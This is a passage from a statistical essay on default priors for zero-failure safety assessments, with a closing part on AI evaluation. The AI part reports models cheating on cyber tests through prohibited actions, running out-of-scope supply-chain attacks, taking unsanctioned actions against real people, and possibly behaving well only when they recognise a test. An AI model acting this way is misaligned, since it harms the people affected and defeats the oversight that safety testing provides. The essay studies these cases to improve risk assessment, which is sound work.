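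This is a reasonable account of learning, but it does not help a regulator decide whether to grant a licence. After the clean 1,000 hours, rates below one in a million per hour have infinite weight and rates above it have finite weight. On Rényi's reading, the assessor may say only how probable compliance is if the rate lies in some region of finite weight, and the regulator has not been told that the rate lies in such a region. A careless assessor might instead take the infinite weight to mean that the system certainly meets the limit.

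An improper posterior can also go unnoticed. Assessors often study complicated models by Gibbs sampling, a simulation that redraws each parameter in turn, given the current values of the others. Lindqvist and Taraldsen discuss a model in which one measurement gives information only about the sum of two unknown quantities with flat priors. Each quantity has a proper distribution given the other, so the program runs normally even though the joint posterior is improper. The simulated values of each quantity drift without settling, but their sum looks stable, and an assessor who plotted only the sum would see nothing wrong. Very wide proper priors produce the same drift, so simulation cannot reliably show whether the posterior is proper.

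### Cutting the prior off

An engineer might argue that the prior should stop at some finite limit, since no real pump fails a billion times a second. Suitable limits make the prior proper, which logically rules out the contradictions, but it is less certain that they make the answers sensible.

Suppose the assessor of the two pumps uses a flat prior on φ up to one failure per hour, and both pumps then last 1,000 hours. The probability that θ is 10 is still about 6 per cent. But under this prior, pump B had only one chance in 1,000 of lasting that long. Both pumps were expected to fail within hours, and records of such early failures give a higher probability that θ is 10. The average over all records with z = 1 is now 25 per cent, as consistency requires, but only about a quarter of those records give a probability near 6 per cent. This share is the same however high the limit is. If the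 engineers knew that such pumps never fail more often than once in 1,000 hours, and set the limit there, the same record would give 16 per cent.

Flatland behaves the same way. With a flat prior over all rows of up to M letters, the statistician will see a row of M or M + 1 letters about two thirds of the time, and can then be certain that the last throw lengthened it. In nearly all the other cases, the posterior probability that it did is still 1/4. These figures average to 3/4, so there is no contradiction. But as Druilhet points out, statisticians usually set such a limit far above any value they expect. Someone who set it at a million letters and saw a row of a thousand would still answer 1/4.

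The prior 1/φ is less sensitive to its limits. If it runs from 10⁻⁹ to 1 per hour, two pumps that both last the same time, anywhere between ten hours and ten million, give 25 per cent to the nearest point. Wider limits would only extend that range. However, this depends on having seen the pumps fail. The next table shows what happens after 1,000 hours without a failure if the prior 1/λ starts at different lower limits. (An upper limit makes hardly any difference, since the record has already made high rates implausible.)

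| Lowest rate allowed, per hour | Posterior mean rate, per hour | Probability that the rate is below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.00012 | 27% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.00008 | 52% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.00005 | 69% |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00003 | 84% |

No engineer could say from experience whether the lowest possible rate is 10⁻¹² or 10⁻²⁰, so a developer could raise the probability of compliance from 69 to 84 per cent by changing the assumed minimum, without running another test.

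The choice of limit matters even more when the prior gives some probability to a perfect system. Suppose half the weight is on a failure rate of exactly zero and the other half is spread evenly between zero and an upper limit. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the probability that the system is perfect is 61 per cent if the limit is one failure in 1,000 hours, and 99.9 per cent if it is one failure per hour. With the higher limit, most of the weight on imperfect systems falls on failure rates that a clean record all but rules out, so the choice of limit can supply nearly all the evidence for perfection. This is a version of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, which Lindqvist and Taraldsen illustrate with a normally distributed measurement.

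### Which safety models are exposed

The basic model with one failure probability per use avoids all these contradictions because its Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), and the uniform prior are both proper. Separate Beta(1/2, 1/2) priors on ten independent parts also form a proper joint prior, so they avoid the contradictions too, although they can overstate the risk of the whole system tenfold.

The Jeffreys prior for a single failure rate, 1/√λ, is improper, but a test of any fixed length gives a proper posterior, and there are no other parameters to marginalise out. Contradictions can arise when an assessor adds a second unknown rate, for example to compare a new pump with an old one, or estimates both the mean and the spread of a set of measurements.

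Improper priors can also fail in hierarchical models, such as the one for rocket launches. In that model, a larger sum a + b in the shared Beta(a, b) distribution means the vehicles are more alike. As the sum grows with the average failure probability held fixed, the vehicles become practically identical, and the probability of the observed record approaches a positive constant. A prior that is flat in a + b with no upper limit therefore puts infinite posterior weight on very large sums, however many launches and failures the record contains. A prior proportional to 1/(a + b) has the same problem.

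If the assessor cuts off the flat prior at a million imaginary flights, 99 per cent of its weight lies above 10,000. Unless the vehicles' records clearly differ, the posterior estimates of their risks will be nearly the same, and a new rocket's own flights will hardly affect its estimate. The assessor needs a proper prior on a + b that reflects how much vehicles have differed in the past, and should prove that the posterior is proper before running any simulation.

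## How much the choice matters when no failure has been seen

The table compares the results of applying each of the common default priors for a single failure probability p to the system with 1,000 uses and no failure, whose regulator wants at most one failure in a million uses. The log-uniform prior is flat in the logarithm of p. For small p it is nearly the same as Jaynes's prior, except that setting a lowest allowed value for p makes it proper.

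| Prior | Posterior mean | 95 per cent credible upper bound | Probability of meeting the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.0010 | 0.0030 | 0.1% |
| Jeffreys | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 3.6% |
| Log-uniform, 10⁻⁹ to 1 | 0.000075 | 0.0004 | 52% |
| Log-uniform, 10⁻¹² to 1 | 0.00005 | 0.0003 | 69% |

Under a uniform prior, after 1,000 trials with no failures, the posterior probability that the failure probability p exceeds x is (1 − x)¹⁰⁰¹. This equals 0.05 when x is about 0.003, which is therefore the 95 per cent upper bound on p. When x is one in a million, it equals about 0.999, so the probability that p is one in a million or lower is only about 0.1 per cent.

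With the Jeffreys prior, the posterior density for small p is roughly proportional to exp(−1000p)/√p. The density of √p is then approximately half of a normal curve centred at zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√2000. A normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre 95 per cent of the time, so the 95 per cent upper bound on p is 1.96²/2000, or 0.0019. The regulator's limit corresponds to √p = 0.001, which is 0.045 standard deviations from zero, so the posterior probability that p is below the limit is 3.6 per cent.

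With the log-uniform prior, the posterior is proportional to (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰/p. Its total weight from 10⁻⁹ to 1 is very nearly

log 10⁹ − (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000) = 20.72 − 7.49 = 13.24.

If the failure probability is below one in a million, a clean record is almost certain, so the weight in that range is log 1000, or 6.91. Dividing by the total weight of 13.24 gives a 52 per cent probability of compliance. The mean failure probability is 1/1,001 divided by 13.24. Lowering the smallest allowed value to 10⁻¹² adds another 6.91 to both weights, which raises the probability of compliance to 13.82/20.15, or 69 per cent.

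### Requirements on the mean and on confidence

The four means differ by a factor of 20, while the probabilities of compliance differ by a factor of nearly 700. A compliant system would almost certainly have produced the clean record, so the posterior probability of compliance is its prior probability divided by the probability of a clean record under that prior. For the uniform prior, this is one in a million divided by one in 1,001. For the Jeffreys prior it is 0.00064/0.018, and for the log-uniform prior from 10⁻⁹ it is 0.33/0.64. With this log-uniform prior, the test raised the probability of compliance only from 33 to 52 per cent, so most of the confidence came from the prior.

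The mean depends less on the prior because it weights each value of p by its size. Values below one in a million add at most one in a million to the mean, so how the prior spreads its weight among them hardly matters. Most of the mean comes from values around one in 1,000, where a thousand uses provide evidence. A confidence requirement, by contrast, counts all the weight below the limit in full, and the record cannot correct that weight.

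A developer could exploit this difference by starting the log-uniform prior at a lower value. If it started at 10⁻⁵⁹, the same thousand uses would give a 95 per cent probability that the system meets the limit, but the mean failure probability would still be nearly eight times the limit. Lowering the mean to one in a million in the same way would require starting the prior at about 10⁻⁴³⁷.

The choice of prior matters most when the test is short compared with the target. The next table gives the number of failure-free uses each prior requires.

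| Prior | Mean of one in a million | 95 per cent confidence in one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Jeffreys | 500,000 | 1,900,000 |
| Log-uniform, 10⁻⁹ to 1 | 118,000 | 770,000 |

With records this long, the choice of prior affects the confidence requirement less than it affects the other requirement. A regulator who demands confidence should therefore also set a minimum length for the test.

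Any claim about a long future run depends on the prior in the same way. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) criticises the uniform prior on these grounds. It shows that after n successes, the probability that all of N trials succeed, counting those n, is (n + 1)/(N + 1), which goes to zero as N grows. Under this prior, our system would have a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching a million uses without a failure, compared with 3 per cent under the Jeffreys prior and 48 per cent under the log-uniform prior from 10⁻⁹. None of these priors can support the claim that the system never fails, because they all give it zero probability, and a hypothesis with zero prior probability keeps zero posterior probability, as *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) explains. Only a prior with some weight on exactly p = 0 can support that claim.

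### Which default performs best

The best-known comparison of priors uses coverage, the share of repetitions in which an interval contains the true value. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated the exact coverage of several types of interval for different numbers of trials and a fine grid of values of p. The Jeffreys interval's coverage, averaged over p, was close to the intended 95 per cent even in small samples, and they recommended it, along with one other interval, for 40 trials or fewer.

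However, this average gives equal weight to all values of p from 0 to 1, so values below 0.01 make up only a hundredth of it. Near zero, Brown and colleagues found a narrow but fairly deep drop in coverage, because the upper limit after a clean record is too small. In their table, the two-sided 95 per cent interval for 30 trials without an event ends at 0.080. Although their study supports the Jeffreys prior more strongly than any other, for records without failures they recommend replacing this limit with an ordinary confidence limit that uses no prior. The new limit is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, which is 0.116 for 30 trials. For our thousand uses, the limit would rise from 0.0025 to 0.0037.

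Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen have concentrated on records with zero events, beginning with *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (2008). In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009), they showed that among the common noninformative priors only the uniform prior and one due to Arnold Zellner agree with the rule of three, and they supported the uniform prior. This agreement is a good reason to prefer the uniform prior if the regulator wants a credible bound that also works as a confidence bound. But the rule of three does not address the probability of compliance, so the agreement does not support the uniform prior's figure of 0.1 per cent.

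Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, found that the conventional priors pull the quantiles of the posterior towards the edge or the middle of the range. The effect is largest when there are few events, but it persists at every sample size. In the running example, for instance, the posterior median is about 0.0007 with the uniform prior, 0.0002 with the Jeffreys prior and 0.0000007 with the log-uniform prior from 10⁻⁹.

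Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) concluded in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that assessors should not use any noninformative default prior when no failures have been seen. In their main example, a contrast agent used by radiologists causes a serious reaction in 0.15 per cent of patients, and a new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The new agent's mean risk is 0.59 per cent under the uniform prior and 0.30 per cent under the Jeffreys prior. Both are higher than the old agent's risk, so a hospital choosing by mean risk would keep the old agent.

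Alternatively, they suppose experts expect the new agent to be as risky as the old one and are 95 per cent sure its risk is below 0.75 per cent. Fitting a Beta distribution to these two judgements gives Beta(0.042, 27.96). After the 167 patients, the mean risk falls to 0.022 per cent, so the hospital would now switch.

That drop is too large for the evidence. The old agent would also have a 78 per cent chance of causing no reactions in 167 patients, yet the estimate for the new one has fallen sevenfold. It fell so far because the fitted distribution puts about half its weight on risks below one in 500 million, a range the experts were not asked about. Winkler and colleagues are right that experts know more than the default priors assume, but two judgements do not determine a prior, and the rest of this one came from the choice of a Beta distribution.

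### Two comparisons on engineering data

Kelly and colleagues, whose pump example showed how slowly Atwood's constrained prior responds to bad data, tried three other priors on the same 50 demands. One was a mixture that gave the pump a 1 per cent chance of being in a degraded state with a failure probability of 0.01. The other two modelled the logarithm of the odds of failure, one with a normal distribution and the other with a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails.

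With zero or one failure, the Cauchy version held the estimate down. From the second failure on, the estimate followed the data about as closely as it would under the Jeffreys prior. After two failures in 50 demands, the constrained prior gives 0.0046 and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.049.

This is useful for detecting a pump that has gone bad, but doesn't help much when no failures have been seen. After 50 demands without a failure, the constrained prior gives a failure probability of 0.00091 and the mixture gives 0.00088, while the Jeffreys prior gives 0.0098. The two informed priors agree because they started from the same mean of 0.001 and the data barely changed it. The comparison measures only how fast each estimate responds to data, not how close it comes to a known failure probability.

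*A Bayesian Approach for Estimating Spacecraft Microbial Bioburden* (Gribok, Seuylemezian and Benardini, 2019) uses counts from InSight, a NASA lander sent to Mars. To avoid contaminating Mars, engineers wipe or swab the hardware and count the bacterial colonies that grow from each sample. About 85 per cent of the mission's 39,379 petri dishes grew none. NASA's rule was to record one colony for any group of parts whose samples grew none. The rule added 2,557 assumed spores to the mission's total, an increase of 1.7 per cent.

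The study applied four priors to eight components. The constrained and maximum-entropy priors both had a mean of 300 colonies per square metre, which came from the cleanliness requirement.

| Prior | Mean density, component with no colonies | Mean density, component with 52 colonies |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 0.81 | 1,094 |
| Constrained | 0.81 | 1,057 |
| Maximum entropy | 1.61 | 1,032 |
| Uniform | 1.62 | 1,104 |

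With no colonies, the uniform prior gives an estimate twice the Jeffreys estimate, and with 52 colonies the two differ by about 1 per cent. The doubling would not have changed any decision, because both estimates are far below the required average of 300. The choice of default prior matters much less when the requirement is lenient relative to what the sample can show.

Gribok and colleagues chose between the priors using Bayes factors, which compare how probable the observed count is under each prior. For one component with no observed colonies, that count was 13 times as probable under the constrained prior as under the Jeffreys prior, and 2,345 times as probable as under the uniform prior. They concluded that the constrained prior seemed the most suitable default.

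These factors are weak evidence. The uniform and Jeffreys priors are improper here, so the probability they give any count depends on where someone cuts them off. If the uniform prior runs from 0 to 2,000 colonies per square metre, the range stated in the paper, the factor is about 64 rather than 2,345. Doubling the range would double the factor without noticeably changing the estimate. The constrained and Jeffreys priors also give estimates for this component within half a per cent of each other, so the choice between them makes no practical difference.

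### Is the uniform prior conservative?

Safety engineers often choose the uniform prior because it seems cautious. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams. The paper uses Laplace's rule of succession to estimate a component's failure probability, and calls the uniform prior behind the rule "generally conservative".

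With a uniform prior, the estimated failure probability of a single component is too high on average if the true probability p is below one half. The average estimate after n trials is (np + 1)/(n + 2), which is greater than p in that range. The estimate can still be too low in a particular test. A component that fails on average twice in 1,000 uses will sometimes go 1,000 uses without failing, and the estimate is then about half the true value.

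The claim also fails when similar systems have done badly. For a newcomer's rocket with two successful launches, the uniform prior gives a failure probability of 0.25. Counting other newcomers' launches as well raises it to 0.60.

The paper's own example shows what can happen when components are combined. A car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians, so their estimated failure probabilities are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. (A later example with the same counts prints these values ten times too small.) If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

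p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 0.000011.

If no two misses coincided in the test, the three sensors together had no recorded failures, and a uniform prior on the whole system would give an estimate of 0.001, about 90 times as high. Werling and colleagues present the difference as a saving, since testing the system as a whole would take about 100 times as much data to reach the lower estimate.

The reduction comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently. If heavy rain sometimes blinded all three at once, the thousand encounters would show only that this happens in fewer than about 3 cases in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. That upper limit is about 270 times the estimate for the system. A uniform prior on each sensor gives no protection against a shared cause of failure. The paper calls its calculation a first analysis and recommends using different types of sensor and modelling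 any common causes that engineers can identify. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't cover unidentified causes.

An error rate set high out of caution can lead us to underestimate a danger, depending on how we use it. Winkler and colleagues became interested in clean records when the newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a rare, dangerous metabolic disorder, after the test had given about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000. If we use the upper bound from the rule of three as the false-positive rate, her chance of having the disorder is just under 2 per cent, compared with 5.3 per cent if we use the mean from an informed prior.

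### What testing cannot show

Werling and colleagues turned to components because testing whole vehicles would take a large fleet and many years. This problem is older than automated driving. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini argued that testing alone cannot support claims of extreme reliability, and Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion for life-critical software.

The thousand-use record has already shown how little a short test distinguishes a good system from a worse one. In general, n clean uses favour a system that exactly meets a limit L over one that fails m times as often by a factor of about

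exp(n(m − 1)L).

If L is one in a million and m is 10, a factor of 20 would require about 330,000 clean uses. If the system is only twice as bad as the limit (m = 2), it would require three million. With m still at 2 and a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, it would require three billion clean hours, or 342 years of continuous running on 1,000 machines.

If the test is much shorter than the period of use it must predict, any strong conclusion about that period must come from the prior. Suppose an assessor wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of surviving another million uses, but has seen only a thousand uses, all without failure. With a Beta(1, b) prior on the probability of failure per use, the chance of surviving m more uses after n without failure is (b + n)/(b + n + m). For this to equal one half when m is a million, b must be 999,000. The assessor must therefore assume 999,000 imaginary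 successes, and the real test supplies only a thousandth of the total evidence.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether redundancy could avoid the problem. Several independently written programs, each modestly reliable, could make a very reliable system if their failures were independent. But they argued that no experiment could establish independence at the level required, because it would have to detect coincident failures as rare as the system failures in question. Their objection also applies to the three sensors, though less severely at 10⁻⁵ than at 10⁻⁹.

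Such systems may still be safe, and a proof of correctness or a very simple design can justify a strong prior that they are. The safety case must then show that these reasons hold, because the test record cannot show this.

### What would settle the choice

Coverage, agreement with the rule of three and speed of response are different aims, so a regulator first has to say what the default is for. The most direct evidence would then come from following systems that have already passed. The regulator could take 100 similar systems, each with a thousand clean uses, and run each for a thousand more. The uniform prior predicts that about 50 of them will fail at least once, compared with 29 under the Jeffreys prior and 5 under the log-uniform prior from 10⁻⁹. If 6 failed, the regulator would have good grounds for rejecting the uniform and Jeffreys priors as descriptions of this group.

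The regulator would learn little about the lowest allowed value from the same experiment. Starting the log-uniform prior at 10⁻¹² changes its prediction from 5 failing systems to 3, a difference that chance could easily hide, but raises the probability of compliance with the one-in-a-million limit from 52 to 69 per cent. The regulator can therefore use experience to correct a default used to predict failures over an observable period. To be confident that a system meets a much stricter limit, the regulator needs either a far longer combined record or reasons based on the design.

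## Default priors for AI failure rates that can be tested

Some AI failures happen often enough for testers to count them. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that every model it had examined sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. AISI defined cheating as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of tests. At such rates the choice of default prior hardly matters. It is harder to say what a tested rate implies for the safety of the model in use.

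### Where a prior enters a safety case

Barrett and five co-authors tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in a safety case for an AI model. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), they apply Assurance 2.0, a method by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to the argument that a model is unable to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. Each claim C at the bottom of the argument rests on some evidence E, and an assessor must supply P(C | E), the probability that the claim is true given the evidence. By Bayes' rule this depends on P(C), the probability before the evidence, so every such claim needs a prior. The method also asks how much the evidence contributed, using measures such as

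log(P(C | E)/P(C)) and P(C | E) − P(C).

If an assessor was 94 per cent sure of a claim before seeing the evidence and 95 per cent sure afterwards, the evidence contributed almost nothing to the high final figure. Assurance 2.0 leaves experts to decide how to obtain the prior probability, P(C), and how much the evidence should raise it.

The worked example is a small part of a larger safety case. It claims that the developer would detect any new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three claims about detection, review and shutdown support this, and four more connect them to their evidence and to the conclusion. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave the three main claims probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. Multiplying all seven probabilities gave a confidence of 0.2. A more cautious method adds up the doubts:

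P(conclusion) ≥ 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ).

Here the doubts add up to more than 1, so the method gives a confidence of zero. (The paper lists independence among the assumptions of both methods, but only the multiplication needs it.)

To reach 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion, each of the seven claims would need a probability of about 99.3 per cent by either method, or odds of about 140 to 1. An assessor who starts at even odds needs evidence that is about 140 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, while one who starts at 90 per cent needs evidence that is only about 15 times as probable. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify 99.3 per cent for claims of this kind, and a full safety case would contain many more such claims.

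Suppose one of the seven claims were that the model takes a harmful unauthorised action in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. Reaching 99.3 per cent confidence in that claim would take about 4,900 runs without such an action under the uniform prior and 3,600 under the Jeffreys prior. At $168 each, 4,900 runs would cost about $800,000. The $168 figure is from a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra tried to take control of a simulated company network built by AISI. The median run cost that much and lasted 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

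To assess claims that no test can settle, Barrett and colleagues ran up to five rounds of the Delphi method with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, each playing an expert. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, this panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the website Metaculus. The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight objections to the safety case was right. Its estimates were between 62 and 73 per cent for seven of them and 19 per cent for the eighth, which was that a model might scheme to get around its training.

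Ten repetitions gave similar answers, which the researchers count as an advantage over human panels. But copies of one model share its errors, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. The narrow range of answers is also suspicious, because the seven objections concern matters as different as undisclosed attacks and biased evaluators. The panel may have been returning something close to the model's usual answer, which would then be a default prior that nobody had chosen.

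Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attach little significance to the absolute figures and recommend using them only for comparisons. In an interview study cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of quantifying confidence in safety cases and only one had a positive view.

### Defaults in the statistics of AI evaluation

Researchers who analyse AI test results have discussed priors mainly because their test sets are small. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) criticise the usual error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem. For an observed success rate s on N questions, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/N). This is zero when a model gets every answer right, so a thousand uses without a failure would appear to prove that the system never fails. They recommend a uniform prior, so that the error bars depend on the test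 results and not on anyone's expectations about the model.

To support this, Bowyer and colleagues ran simulations in which they drew true success rates from a uniform distribution, generated test sets of 3 to 100 questions, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95 per cent intervals contained it 92.5 per cent of the time, while the Bayesian intervals came close to their target at every size. But the Bayesian result was guaranteed on average, because the true rates were drawn from the same prior that the Bayesian analysis used. When they tried other distributions of true rates, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the usual ones.

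The main simulations include few rare failures, since only one rate in a hundred drawn from a uniform distribution is below 1 per cent. The recommended interval can miss the true rate of such failures because it leaves out 2.5 per cent of the posterior at each end. After a thousand uses without a failure, it runs from 0.000025 to 0.0037. A system that fails once in a million uses would almost always get through a thousand without failing, and the interval would then exclude its true rate of 0.000001. An assessor of rare failures should use a one-sided upper bound.

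AISI statisticians Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue in *HiBayES* that a uniform prior, which treats all performance levels as equally likely, is often unreasonable because evaluators usually know whether a task is easy or hard. They use hierarchical models, which pool results across tasks much as the rocket-launch models pool results across vehicles. Their default prior for average performance is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the scale log(p/(1 − p)), which puts about 95 per cent of its weight on average performance between 12 and 88 per cent. This suits ordinary test scores, such as the 47 per cent in coding and 84 per cent in reasoning that they estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

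This prior does not suit rare failures. A rate of 1 in 1,000 lies almost seven standard deviations from its centre. The other settings in the example allow more variation, but under the whole model the probability of a rate below 1 in 1,000 is still only about one in a million. After a thousand uses without a failure, the model would put the mean failure rate at about 0.002, twice the figure from the uniform prior. Luettgau and colleagues advise users to check what a prior implies before fitting a model, and doing so for a rare failure would reveal the problem.

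The field has not settled on a convention. A follow-up to HiBayES, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, finds that hierarchical Bayesian models gave the most stable estimates in a test of AI agents, but that evaluators still rarely use them. The toolkit in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses frequentist methods, although its developers call a Bayesian version an exciting direction for future work.

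### Why deployment may differ from the test

All these priors describe the failure rate under test conditions. The resulting estimates apply to deployment only if future uses are exchangeable with the test runs, and there are several reasons to doubt this for AI models. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note cautioning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

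Users give models tasks that the testers did not think of, and may let them work for longer. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power in a test changes the measured capability. A test can also overstate the risk. The simulated company network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended.

Some users also choose their inputs to cause a failure. In 2025, testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought them useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with another technique, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the resulting attack succeeded about 50 per cent of the time. A sample of ordinary uses would not have revealed this attack. For deliberate attacks, the effort needed to cause a failure is more informative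 than the failure rate per use. According to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The testers still found some way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

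Developers also replace their models every few months. In September 2026 AISI published a test of how often OpenAI's models attacked simulated software projects outside the scope of their task. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this activity.

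An assessor who had used GPT-5.6 Sol's attack rate as the expected rate for Astra would have underestimated Astra's rate by a factor of nearly five. Testing Astra would correct the error only slowly if the prior carried much weight. Suppose the assessor counts the older model's record as 100 imaginary runs with 6.3 attacks, then tests Astra 48 times and sees 14 attacks (29.2 per cent). The posterior mean is (6.3 + 14)/148, or 13.7 per cent. If the record counted as only ten imaginary runs, the posterior mean would be 25 per cent.

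A hierarchical model of successive AI models has the same weakness if it treats them as exchangeable, because their order may carry information. Assuming a steady trend would also be risky, because how two models compare can depend on which violations a test looks for. In its own tests, OpenAI found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, while AISI found the opposite.

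Capabilities can change even more abruptly. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over AISI's simulated company network, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. Suppose the older model had made 12 attempts and failed every time. An assessor who started from a uniform prior and treated the two models as interchangeable would then have given the newer model about a one in five million chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. A predecessor's record is therefore very weak evidence for a safety case that relies on a model's inability to do harm.

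Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. AISI names this as the main limitation of its September results. If a model recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those, its failure rate in deployment is 1/(1 − r) times the tested rate. The factor is 10 if it recognises nine tests in ten, and 1,000 if it recognises 999 in 1,000. Tests could also overstate the failure rate, since a model might attack a target because it believes the target is simulated.

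An accident in July 2026 showed how hard this is to judge. AISI was testing seven models on two cybersecurity challenges, in 122 runs altogether, according to its incident report. The agents had access to the live internet, and in 10 runs they took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. AISI knew of no resulting harm. It is uncertain how far the model in the most serious case recognised that it was dealing with real people, according to AISI's technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

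With 10 failures in 122 runs, the estimated failure rate is 8.9 per cent under the uniform prior and 8.5 per cent under the Jeffreys prior. But the technical report also counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of which did not target a real person or organisation. If each instance came from a different run, counting them all as failures would give a rate of about 16 per cent. The definition of a failure mattered far more here than the choice of prior.

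### An unknown factor between test and use

An assessor can represent these doubts by multiplying the tested failure rate by an unknown factor F. Suppose a model has completed a thousand test runs without a harmful action, so its mean failure rate under the uniform prior is about 0.001. The assessor thinks F could be anywhere from 1 to 1,000 and gives it a log-uniform prior. F then has a one-in-three chance of being below 10, the same chance of being between 10 and 100, and the same of being above 100. Its mean is

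(1000 − 1)/log 1000 = 999/6.91 = 145.

If F is independent of the tested rate, the expected rate in deployment is 145 times 0.001, or about 0.14. Some of the products exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. Counting those as 1 lowers the result to 0.12. Every figure in the table includes this correction.

| Largest possible factor | Expected failure rate, uniform prior | Expected failure rate, Jeffreys prior |
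|---|---|---|
| 1 (deployment matches the test) | 0.0010 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 0.0039 | 0.0020 |
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.065 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The choice between the uniform and Jeffreys priors changes the estimate by a factor of two at most. Raising the largest possible F from 10 to 1,000 changes it by a factor of about 30, so the estimate now depends mainly on the prior on F. Allowing for tests that are harsher than reality, by letting F range from 1/1,000 to 1,000, only halves the expected rate, because the few very large values of F dominate the average.

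More testing lowers the estimated failure rate but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about F. To bring the expected failure rate in deployment down to 0.001, the developer would need about 145,000 test runs without a failure if F could be as high as 1,000, but about 3,900 if F could be no higher than 10. A developer might therefore gain more from making tests realistic than from running more of them.

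Evidence from deployment is stronger still. With F between 1 and 1,000, a hundred monitored uses without a failure lower the expected failure rate from 0.12 to about 0.004, and a thousand lower it to 0.0007. Regulators can also use deployment records to check the prior. Under the prior, a model with a clean test record has only about a one in ten chance of completing its first thousand uses without a failure. If most earlier models with clean test records had done so, the prior on F would be too pessimistic.

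An assessor who could not defend a log-uniform prior might use conservative Bayesian inference, but it would not help much here. If the assessor is 90 per cent confident that F is at most 10 and assumes nothing about the rest, the worst-case failure rate is still about 0.11.

### What rules and risk reports ask for

Current AI rules do not require developers to state such numbers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who follow it must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, but they can use a grade such as "moderate" or "critical", or a table of likelihood against impact, instead of a number. They must also define measurable tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and allow a safety margin. The code sets no maximum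 probability of harm and no default prior. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers "foreseeable and material" risks of catastrophe but does not attach a probability to either word.

Developers mostly use verbal grades as well. In its post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the model's cybersecurity capabilities met its "critical threshold", and that safeguards must therefore "robustly prevent" certain kinds of misuse. Anthropic's October 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 judged the risk very low but not completely negligible. Some researchers try to estimate risk numerically. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts from an estimate of the risk without AI, adjusts it using the judgements of human experts and language models, and combines the results in a network of conditional probabilities.

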